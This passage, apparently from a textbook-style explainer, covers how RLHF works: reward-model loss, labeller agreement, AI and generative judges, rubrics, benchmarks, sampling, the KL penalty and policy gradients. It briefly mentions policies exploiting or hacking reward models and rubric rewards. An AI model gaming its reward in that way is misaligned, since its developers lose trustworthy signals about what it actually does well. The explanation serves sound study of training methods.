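The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. For one comparison, the loss is

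loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The reward model is trained with the same loss as in pretraining, −log p, except that p is the probability the model assigns to a person's choice between two completions rather than to the next token.

Suppose the reward model gives two completions scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose the first completion, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose the second.

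| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. In the example, this probability is 0.27 when the labeller agrees with the model and 0.73 when the labeller disagrees, so a disagreement changes the scores almost three times as much. The scores hardly change when the model already gave 95% probability to the response the labeller chose.

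Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the players' ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gap of 1 between two reward-model scores is equivalent to about 174 Elo points. The analogy is limited because a chess federation stores a rating for each player and updates it after each game, whereas a reward model has to compute ratings for texts that nobody has compared.

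Reward-model scores, like Elo ratings, are relative. If the completions in the example scored 11.5 and 10.5, the gap would still be 1, and neither the prediction nor the loss would change. Labellers never compare completions of different prompts, so the loss doesn't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A limerick that scores 4 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. Breakout scores, by contrast, can be compared across games, and 400 points is always better than 300.

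Multiplying the scores changes the loss. For example, doubling scores of 1.5 and 0.5 to 3 and 1 raises the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. Before any normalisation, the spread of the scores therefore reflects how consistently people chose.

The Bradley-Terry formula treats every disagreement between readers as random. Suppose 60% of readers always want a warm reply to a worried message and 40% always want a blunt one. The fitted gap in reward between the two replies is log(60/40), or 0.41, the same as if every reader slightly preferred the warm reply and chose it 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning on that reward would favour warm replies for everyone.

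The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people almost never make mistakes when the difference in reward is large. With a difference of 5, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the worse option is 0.7%, and a single mistaken label produces a loss of 5.0. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time. This raises the predicted chance to 5.6% and lowers the loss to 2.9, so careless labels distort the reward model less.

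### How good the labels are, and what more of them buys

In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, where people chose among four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues reached the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers mentioned earlier, on choices between two options. Random guesses would match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two, so the last column of this table puts each figure on a scale from chance (0%) to full agreement (100%). For the first row, that is (60 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 47%.

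| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Distance from guessing to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, researchers with one another | 4 | about 60% | 47% |
| 2019, researchers with labellers, sentiment | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| 2019, researchers with labellers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| 2020, researchers with one another | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| 2020, labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 54% |

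This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the researchers found the judgements about equally difficult in both projects and that the labelling improved. In 2019 the labelling company received written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. In 2020 the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The 2019 labels led the policy to copy whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied text to check quickly that a summary was accurate.

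Disagreement between labellers also limits how accurate a reward model can appear to be. On summaries of news articles, two of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed 66.9% of the time, and the larger reward model matched a labeller 66.5% of the time. A better model could exceed the labellers' rate of agreement. If 79% of labellers preferred the same summary in every pair, two of them would agree 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). A reward model could then match a labeller at most 79% of the time, by always choosing the more popular summary.

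The reward model was better at detecting specific errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. However, the model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter.

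Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons therefore added about 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 3.3 points would require 512,000 comparisons, whereas a larger model needs more computation but no extra labelling.

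Simple preferences need much less data. On the sentiment task, labellers chose a policy based on 5,000 labels over one based on 20,000 in 48% of comparisons. The underlying language model's existing knowledge also matters. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times as large.

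### Labels from AI models

A language model can compare responses in place of a human labeller, at a fraction of the cost and without fatigue. A developer can train an ordinary reward model on its choices or use its judgments directly as the reward.

Malik and colleagues' benchmark gives some indication of how reliable such a judge would be. For each prompt, the judge has to pick the one good completion out of four. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 89.8% of the mathematics prompts, 75.5% of those that test factual accuracy and 61.9% of those with a precise instruction, such as to answer without the letter u. The factual figure partly measures agreement between AI judges, because Malik and colleagues used two language models to decide which completions were accurate and kept only those on which both agreed. They tested judges from 2025, and newer models may do better.

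AI labels are easiest to justify when the model can check the answer, as in mathematics. When the standard is what people like, the model has to predict human preferences, and its errors are likely to be systematic. Such errors repeat across its labels, so they don't average out in training as the varied mistakes of many people partly do. Developers still need human comparisons to find these errors.

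### Reward models that write a critique first

A standard reward model scores a completion in a single pass through the network. A generative reward model writes an explanation before naming the better of two completions, so it can work through a calculation or check a claim before giving a verdict. *Reward Auditor* (2025) explains how to convert the verdict, "A" or "B", which comes at the end of the text, into scores. Each completion's score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to its letter at that point. If the probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the scores are −0.22 and −1.61. A Bradley-Terry model would need the same gap of 1.39 to predict an 80% preference for A.

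Developers can use the same human comparisons to train reward models that output a score and reward models that name the better of two texts. *LitBench* (2025) trained three models on pairs of stories. The first output a score, the second named the better story immediately, and the third reasoned before naming it. The third learned from explanations that GPT-4.1 had written.

*Think Twice* (2025) compares the approaches on three benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which outputs only a score, had the best result on RewardBench (95.1) but scored only 70.9 on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and misleading style. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a model of the same size that writes critiques, scored lower than INF-ORM on both RewardBench (93.3) and RMB (65.6 against 70.5), so writing a critique doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The paper's own model, which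 has 14 billion parameters and reasons in two rounds, scored 92.1 on RewardBench, 85.9 on RM-Bench and 74.7 on RMB. Its average was 84.2, against INF-ORM's 78.8. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters averaged only 64.3, so the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on how well the model can already reason.

A correct verdict can also rest on poor reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests for this by comparing a model's critiques with written feedback from people. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist, and a matching procedure pairs the checklist items with the claims in the model's critique. The critique's F1 score is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items and claims. If a critique makes five claims and three of them match items on a four-item checklist, it scores 6/9, or 0.67.

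The main drawback of critiques is the computation they require. An ordinary reward model reads a completion once, while a generative one may write hundreds of tokens about it. A generative model that judges pairs needs even more computation when the policy writes many answers to each prompt, because 16 answers form 120 pairs.

### Written rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain or avoid, with a weight for each criterion. It comes closer than the other methods to a game's scoring rules. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in words is

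reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features avoided) / (sum of all weights)

where negative weights count by their size. Consider an invented rubric for a question about a child's cold. Explaining when to see a doctor is worth 5, giving the correct dose of a painkiller is worth 3, and recommending antibiotics has a weight of −4. An answer that explains when to see a doctor, omits the dose and doesn't mention antibiotics gets (5 + 4) / 12, or 0.75. If it also recommended antibiotics, it would get 5/12, or 0.42.

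*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that checking an answer against a key is a special case of grading with a rubric, in which the rubric has only one criterion. Most criteria are less clear-cut, so a language model usually decides whether an answer meets them. "Does the text give a dose?" may be easier for that model to answer than "Which text is better?", and a developer can see where an answer lost points. But someone has to write a rubric for each prompt, and an answer can meet every criterion and still be unhelpful.

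Comparisons are still useful for producing the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric from the prompt and another to choose between two completions using that rubric. Both models get a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference. The system therefore learns its criteria from the same kind of data as a Bradley-Terry model, but writes them in words that people can inspect.

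### How researchers test reward models

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the chosen completion the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a public benchmark, with chosen and rejected completions for prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety. The best models soon scored above 90%, which made them hard to tell apart.

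Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good completion and three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This format alone lowers scores. A model that ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time would rank the good completion above all three bad ones 73% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

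A subset called Ties covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. The table shows some of the published results as percentages. "Judge" marks a language model that evaluates answers in text.

| Model | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
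|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Score only | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

The leading model has only 8 billion parameters, so training data can matter more than size. It still failed on a third of the precise instructions, even though a few lines of code can check requirements such as whether a text contains the letter u. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of its cases to develop written guidance for AI judges and tests the judges on the rest.

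### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A reward model's benchmark score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well a policy trained with that reward model will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. They had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 completions on tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills, and the correlation between the results and the benchmark scores was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, an update rule that limits how far each batch can change the policy. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those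 with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ranking completions correctly is enough for picking the best one, but not for training the policy. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of completions that score above the others, so it also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the completions that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the update barely changes the policy.

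Suppose a policy writes four completions, and one reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the correct order. Another scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6, which reverses the best two. The first model ranks all six pairs correctly, and the second ranks five correctly. But the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.000125 for the first model and 0.085 for the second, 680 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed for a given improvement. The limit is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so dividing the variance by eight doubles it. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't completely solve the problem, because a model's scores may differ widely between nonsense and sensible text but very little between one sensible answer and another.

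To test the theory, the researchers used an existing reward model in place of the human judge, so they knew the "true" reward of every completion. They trained five new reward models on its choices, varying the share of comparisons that came from the policy's own completions. They also built an artificial model that ranked everything correctly but gave scores that were close together. The table shows three of the five trained models, with all scores on a common scale.

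| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on other models' completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's completions | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' completions | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial model with perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

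The policy trained on the artificial model improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. In the first rounds of training, using a learned reward model worked better than using the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' completions. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

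These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to train a policy, so the negative correlation for accuracy isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy that learns quickly from an inaccurate reward eventually stops improving or gets worse. In a further experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance and low accuracy raised the scores it gave the most, but didn't produce the best policy.

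Self-play largely protects AlphaZero from low variance in its game results. When the two sides are evenly matched and there are no draws, the result is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the variance is 1. Against an opponent that AlphaZero beat 99% of the time, the variance would be 0.04, and it would learn very little from most games. A reward model has no similar mechanism to keep its scores spread out as the policy improves.

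Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's typical answers well and another's poorly. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model therefore differed from one policy to the next. Malik and colleagues saw a related effect when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Their policy was Tulu 3, and some of their reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both derive from the same pretrained model, but the Llama-based reward models gave much worse results, even when they had high benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model.

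## Sampling prompts, generating outputs and scoring them

Reinforcement learning on text can begin once the reward model is able to supply rewards, as an emulator does for games. In each round, the policy generates one or more completions for each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. The training program then subtracts a penalty for completions that have become much more probable than they were before reinforcement learning started. It uses the result as the reward to update the policy before the next round.

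Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs used batches of 512 prompt-completion pairs. Each prompt was a post or article of up to 500 tokens, and the policy generated a summary of up to 75 tokens. With each pair counted as one episode, two million episodes take about 3,900 batches.

The loop needs several large networks at once. Lambert lists the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy (the reference model) for computing the penalty and, with PPO, a value function. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the policy, reward model and value function were all the same size. DQN needed only its network and a frozen copy of it, because an ordinary program kept the score.

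### Choosing the prompts

In RLHF, the prompt is the starting state, so the developer's choice of prompts determines which tasks the policy is trained on. For example, a policy trained only to summarise Reddit posts gets no direct reward for writing good poems. AlphaZero's developers didn't have to choose starting positions for Go, because every game starts from an empty board.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose prompts for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. Most came from customers who had tried earlier versions on a web page, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 per user and filtered out personal information. They also put all of each user's prompts in either the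 training set or the test set, so the test prompts came from people whose requests the model had not been trained on.

Among the customer prompts for the reward model, 45.6% asked for a new piece of text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% asked for ideas and only 4.2% asked for a summary. The first version had no such prompts to draw on, because people rarely gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Labellers therefore wrote prompts themselves, some from imagination and some based on what people on the waiting list said they wanted to do.

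Prompts for reinforcement learning take little work to prepare because nobody has to answer or label them. Ouyang and colleagues had about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with human rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 with neither for reinforcement learning. The reward model has to judge answers to the reinforcement learning prompts, so they should resemble the prompts it was trained on. Here both sets came largely from the same customers.

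### Sampling the completions

The policy has to try different completions to find out which ones score well. DQN varied its play by choosing some actions at random, eventually about one in ten. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so choosing one token in ten at random would put two or three tokens that almost certainly made no sense into a 24-token continuation. A language model instead gets variety by sampling from its own probabilities, so it mostly explores plausible completions.

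A setting called temperature controls how varied the model's outputs are. The program divides the network's raw score for each token by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the model always takes the most probable token. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for their other tasks. They built the division into the starting model, so it affected both the reference model and the policy.

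Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their final tests because it gave better summaries. During training, it would make every completion of a prompt identical, so the policy would never learn whether another was better. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, notes that the temperature also has to be high enough for completions to differ in a simpler method, in which the developer generates several completions and fine-tunes the model on the best.

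The developer also decides how many completions to draw per prompt. A batch of 512 completions can cover 512 prompts once each or 32 prompts 16 times each. Covering more prompts gives the model broader practice, but a single score of 1.2 isn't enough to tell whether that is good for the prompt. PPO uses its value function to estimate this. Methods such as the one DeepSeek used for R1 compare completions of the same prompt with one another and, as Lambert notes, often use far more samples per prompt.

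DQN could learn from records up to a million frames old, but policy-gradient methods need recent samples because the update depends on what the current policy is likely to write. Generating text therefore takes much of the training time, especially for reasoning models whose answers run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens. One very long answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it is finished. Developers often generate completions on some machines while updating the policy on others, and accept that the completions come from a slightly older version of the policy.

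Some completions reach the length limit before they end. A reward model trained on finished texts may score these unpredictably, so Lambert recommends scoring only completions that finish and penalising the rest. Ziegler and colleagues similarly gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. On their normalised scale, this was one standard deviation below the average score for the original model's completions.

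### One action or many

A developer can describe either the whole completion or each token as an action. Statisticians call the whole-completion version a contextual bandit, after the slot machine ("one-armed bandit"), which also pays out after a single choice.

Both descriptions give a completion the same probability. If a three-token completion has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.08. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities, −0.69, −1.61 and −0.22, add up to about −2.53, the logarithm of 0.08. Programs use the sum because the product soon becomes tiny as tokens are added. Patel calculates that nine tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 32,000, have a joint probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴¹.

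A game can't be treated as a single action so easily. If a Go player wrote down all her moves in advance, the plan would fail at the opponent's first unexpected reply. In Breakout, the emulator moves the ball, and the program has to respond to where it goes. Wolfe explains in *REINFORCE* that the "environment" of a language model only appends the chosen token. The policy produces everything from the first token to the last, so a developer loses no information by treating the whole completion as one choice. This changes when a model uses tools, because a search engine or a program can return something unexpected.

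Treating the whole output as one action assigns credit differently from treating each token as an action. Suppose a 40-token summary is good except for one wrong name and gets a score of −0.5. If the summary is a single action, the low score counts against all 40 tokens. The policy can learn that the name was at fault only from other samples, in which similar wording with the right name scores better. If each token is an action, a value function can predict the final score after every token. Its prediction might drop from 0.8 to −0.4 at the wrong name, so most of the penalty would fall there. However, the value function is another large network, and it has to learn to make these predictions from scores that arrive only at the end.

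Wolfe thinks treating the whole response as one action suits language models, because a single reward for the response gives little information about any one token. The simpler algorithms he recommends do this, whereas PPO treats each token as an action. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO, but their reward model scored only finished summaries, so every token before the last had a score of zero. This is closer to Go, where the reward comes at the end of the game, than to Breakout, where the player earns points during play.

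Neither description normally uses a discount. With DQN's γ of 0.99, the reward for a 75-token summary would be multiplied by 0.99⁷⁴, or 48%, at the first token. For a 500-token answer, the figure would be 0.7%, although the opening matters as much as the end. Discounting would also favour short answers whenever the score was positive, because the reward would arrive sooner. Lambert expects discounting may become useful again for agents that take many separate steps, such as running code or browsing the web.

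### The KL penalty

The reward isn't simply the reward model's score. Ziegler and colleagues used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the completion and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the completion, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The coefficient β sets how much the difference matters.

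Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy writes two summaries of the same post. A plain summary scores 1.8 and has a log-ratio of 6, so the policy is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely to write it as the reference model is. A gushing summary scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 12, so the policy is about 163,000 times as likely to write it as the reference model is.

| Summary | Score | Log-ratio | Penalty | Reward |
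|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Gushing | 2.0 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The reward model scores the gushing summary higher, but after the penalty the plain one has the higher reward. The order depends on β. At 0.03, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit posts, the gushing summary would have the higher reward, 1.64 to 1.62.

The log-ratio can be negative for a single completion. If the policy is half as likely as the reference model to write that completion, the log-ratio is −0.69 and the penalty becomes a small bonus. The average log-ratio over the policy's own completions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name. It is never negative and is measured in nats. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 10 nats. Over 24 tokens that is 0.42 nats per token, so the policy was typically about 1.5 times as likely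 as the reference model to choose each token it wrote.

Because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, a program can also apply the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, with the reward model's score added at the last token. If the plain summary had only four tokens, with log-ratios of 2, 0.5, 3 and 0.5, their rewards would be −0.2, −0.05, −0.3 and 1.75. These still add up to 1.2, but the per-token penalties show which tokens moved furthest from the reference model.

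The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single completion for each prompt, and it keeps the policy's text similar to the text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task's definition. Labellers judged how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy for positive sentiment without the penalty, the output included "easily easily easily!" and "Love this ride instantly".

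The penalty can't correct a bad reward, as an accident during the same project showed. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy trained towards whatever the reward model rated worst. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a sign in the penalty, which still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

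### The policy that the penalty leads to

The formula determines which policy would be best. At the optimum, every completion of a prompt has the same reward after the penalty. If one had more than another, the policy could raise its average by making that completion slightly more probable. Doing so increases the log-ratio and therefore the penalty, so the advantage shrinks until it disappears. Setting r − β log(π/ρ) to the same constant for every completion and solving for π gives

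π\*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The best policy's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divided by the total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible completions, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the factors exp(score/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total of 2.15 gives new probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.25, the factors are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, and the new probability of C is about 0.95.

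| | A | B | C | Average score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

With β = 1, B remains slightly more probable than C despite its lower score, because the reference model gave B a much higher probability than C. Without a penalty, the best policy would always write C, even if C scored only 0.001 more than B.

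Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change this optimum, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Reward-model scores for different prompts therefore don't need to be comparable, and they aren't. The spread of the scores does matter, since doubling them has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 therefore means little unless the developer also says how the reward model's scores are scaled.

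*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states that a completion with zero probability under the reference model stays impossible, however high its score. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a whole sequence can come very close. If β is 0.1, Patel's nine random tokens, which have a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴¹, would need to score about 9.1 points higher than a completion with a reference probability of 0.1 to become equally likely. An error that large would be enormous for a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, but at β = 0.03 an error of 2.7 points would be enough.

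Nobody can list every completion to calculate the optimum, so training samples completions and only approaches it. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training came in a test where a sentiment classifier replaced the human judges, so they knew the true reward. They estimated the best possible reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million episodes, the trained policy still fell well short of that estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

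### Why a program that starts from random play needs no anchor

DQN and AlphaZero had no reference policy to stay near. They began with random play, which contained nothing worth preserving. If DQN had used its starting policy as the reference, the penalty would have discouraged it from improving. In a game with four actions, a player that always picks one particular action in each situation is four times as likely to take that action as a random player, which gives a log-ratio of 1.39 per action. Over 1,000 actions that adds up to 1,386, so with β = 0.1 the penalty would be 139 points.

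Before RLHF, a language model can already write grammatically, state facts and follow a conversation, and the reward model doesn't explicitly test most of these abilities. According to Lambert, this strong starting point is why RLHF needs something to stop the policy drifting too far from the original model.

A valuable starting policy only partly explains the need for an anchor. AlphaGo also started from one, trained to imitate strong human players, but it could move as far from human play as winning required. A win counts however unusual the moves are, whereas a reward model's score becomes less trustworthy as the text becomes less like its training data. The anchor matters most when the starting policy has abilities worth preserving and the reward is reliable only near that policy.

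### Choosing β, or dropping the penalty

A developer can fix β in advance, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries, with 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They found, however, that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training:

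e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 15, the first line gives 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL stayed too high, β would double after 35 such adjustments. The target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptive writing.

Lambert says in *Lecture 10* (2026) that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β, or to none. The open-source training program open-instruct uses 0.05. It also applies the penalty separately in the update, as is common in methods that compare completions of the same prompt, instead of subtracting it from the reward.

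Many recent training runs for reasoning set β to zero. A program that checks a mathematical answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy near its starting point, and the KL penalty can slow learning. Lambert's examples include GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, which don't keep a reference model. He also shows a run that trained OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, with β = 0 for about a million episodes. Its reward rose steadily, while its KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy. He cites research finding that training on the policy's own samples favours solutions close to the original model, so this training may itself limit the drift.

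For agents that use tools over many turns, the more urgent problem is drift between the copy of the model that generates outputs and the copy being trained. The two copies often run on different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and the generating copy may also be a few updates old. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line, Lambert and his co-authors saw no instability in tasks with fewer than five turns, but it increased beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they left it out. Newer methods instead ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies.

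Other experiments favour keeping a small penalty. *Translation with Thought* (2026) tested several values of β while training a model to reason before translating. With β = 0, the outputs became much shorter and less informative. Values of 0.001 and 0.005 gave the best translations, while 0.02 and 0.05 slightly restricted the policy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward came only from the model's own confidence, and a β of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These results are consistent with the reasoning runs if the penalty helps most when the reward is least reliable. Each experiment covers only a few models, so a developer with a new task still has to try several values.

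### How many episodes for how many labels

Ziegler and colleagues used two million episodes per policy and at most 60,000 human labels, so they had at least 33 scored completions for every label. The style policies that used 5,000 labels had 400 scored completions per label. Each label covered four completions, so people looked at no more than 240,000 completions in any run.

Two million fine-tuning episodes are about a tenth of the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played. If each token counts as an action, however, two million 24-token continuations contain 48 million actions, close to the 50 million frames on which DQN trained for each Atari game.

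Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, as AlphaZero does with its policy and value outputs, but couldn't make it work. AlphaZero learns both outputs from the same games, whereas their reward model learned from labels, which were far fewer than the episodes used to train the policy. Keeping the reward model accurate required many passes through the labels, which led to memorisation.

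Later projects divided their data differently. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 that was later applied to OLMo 2, used far more preference data but relatively few prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's approximate figures.

| Project | Preference data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 to 60,000 choices among four completions | 2 million episodes |
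| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | About 1 million pairs | About 10,000 prompts |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because Tülu 3 used its preference pairs in a separate stage, then applied reinforcement learning to tasks that a program could check. The number of episodes can also exceed the number of prompts, since a policy can answer each prompt many times.

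## Turning scores into parameter updates

Once every completion in a batch has a penalised reward, the training program changes the policy's weights to make the better completions more probable. Developers mostly do this with policy gradients, the kind of update that improved AlphaGo's policy network through self-play. They use this method because a language model usually has neither action values to move toward a target, as DQN does, nor a search to imitate, as AlphaZero does.

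### The policy gradient

For a prompt x, training should raise the average reward of the completions the policy writes:

J = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y)

The sum runs over every possible completion y, and R is the penalised reward. The gradient ∇J lists how fast J changes as each weight changes. A change in the weights alters the probabilities but not the reward for a given text, so

∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) · R(x, y)

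There are far too many completions to add up this sum. A program can't estimate it by sampling either, because ∇π isn't a probability distribution. The log-derivative identity solves this. The derivative of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)

Each term now has the weight π(y|x), so the sum is an average over the policy's own completions. The program can estimate that average by sampling a few completions, computing R · ∇log π for each and taking the mean.

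Moving the weights in the direction of the factor ∇log π(y|x) makes completion y more probable. The logarithm of a completion's probability is a sum over its tokens, so this direction is also a sum, with one term per token. A positive reward pushes the probability of all the tokens up and a negative reward pushes it down, more strongly the larger its magnitude.

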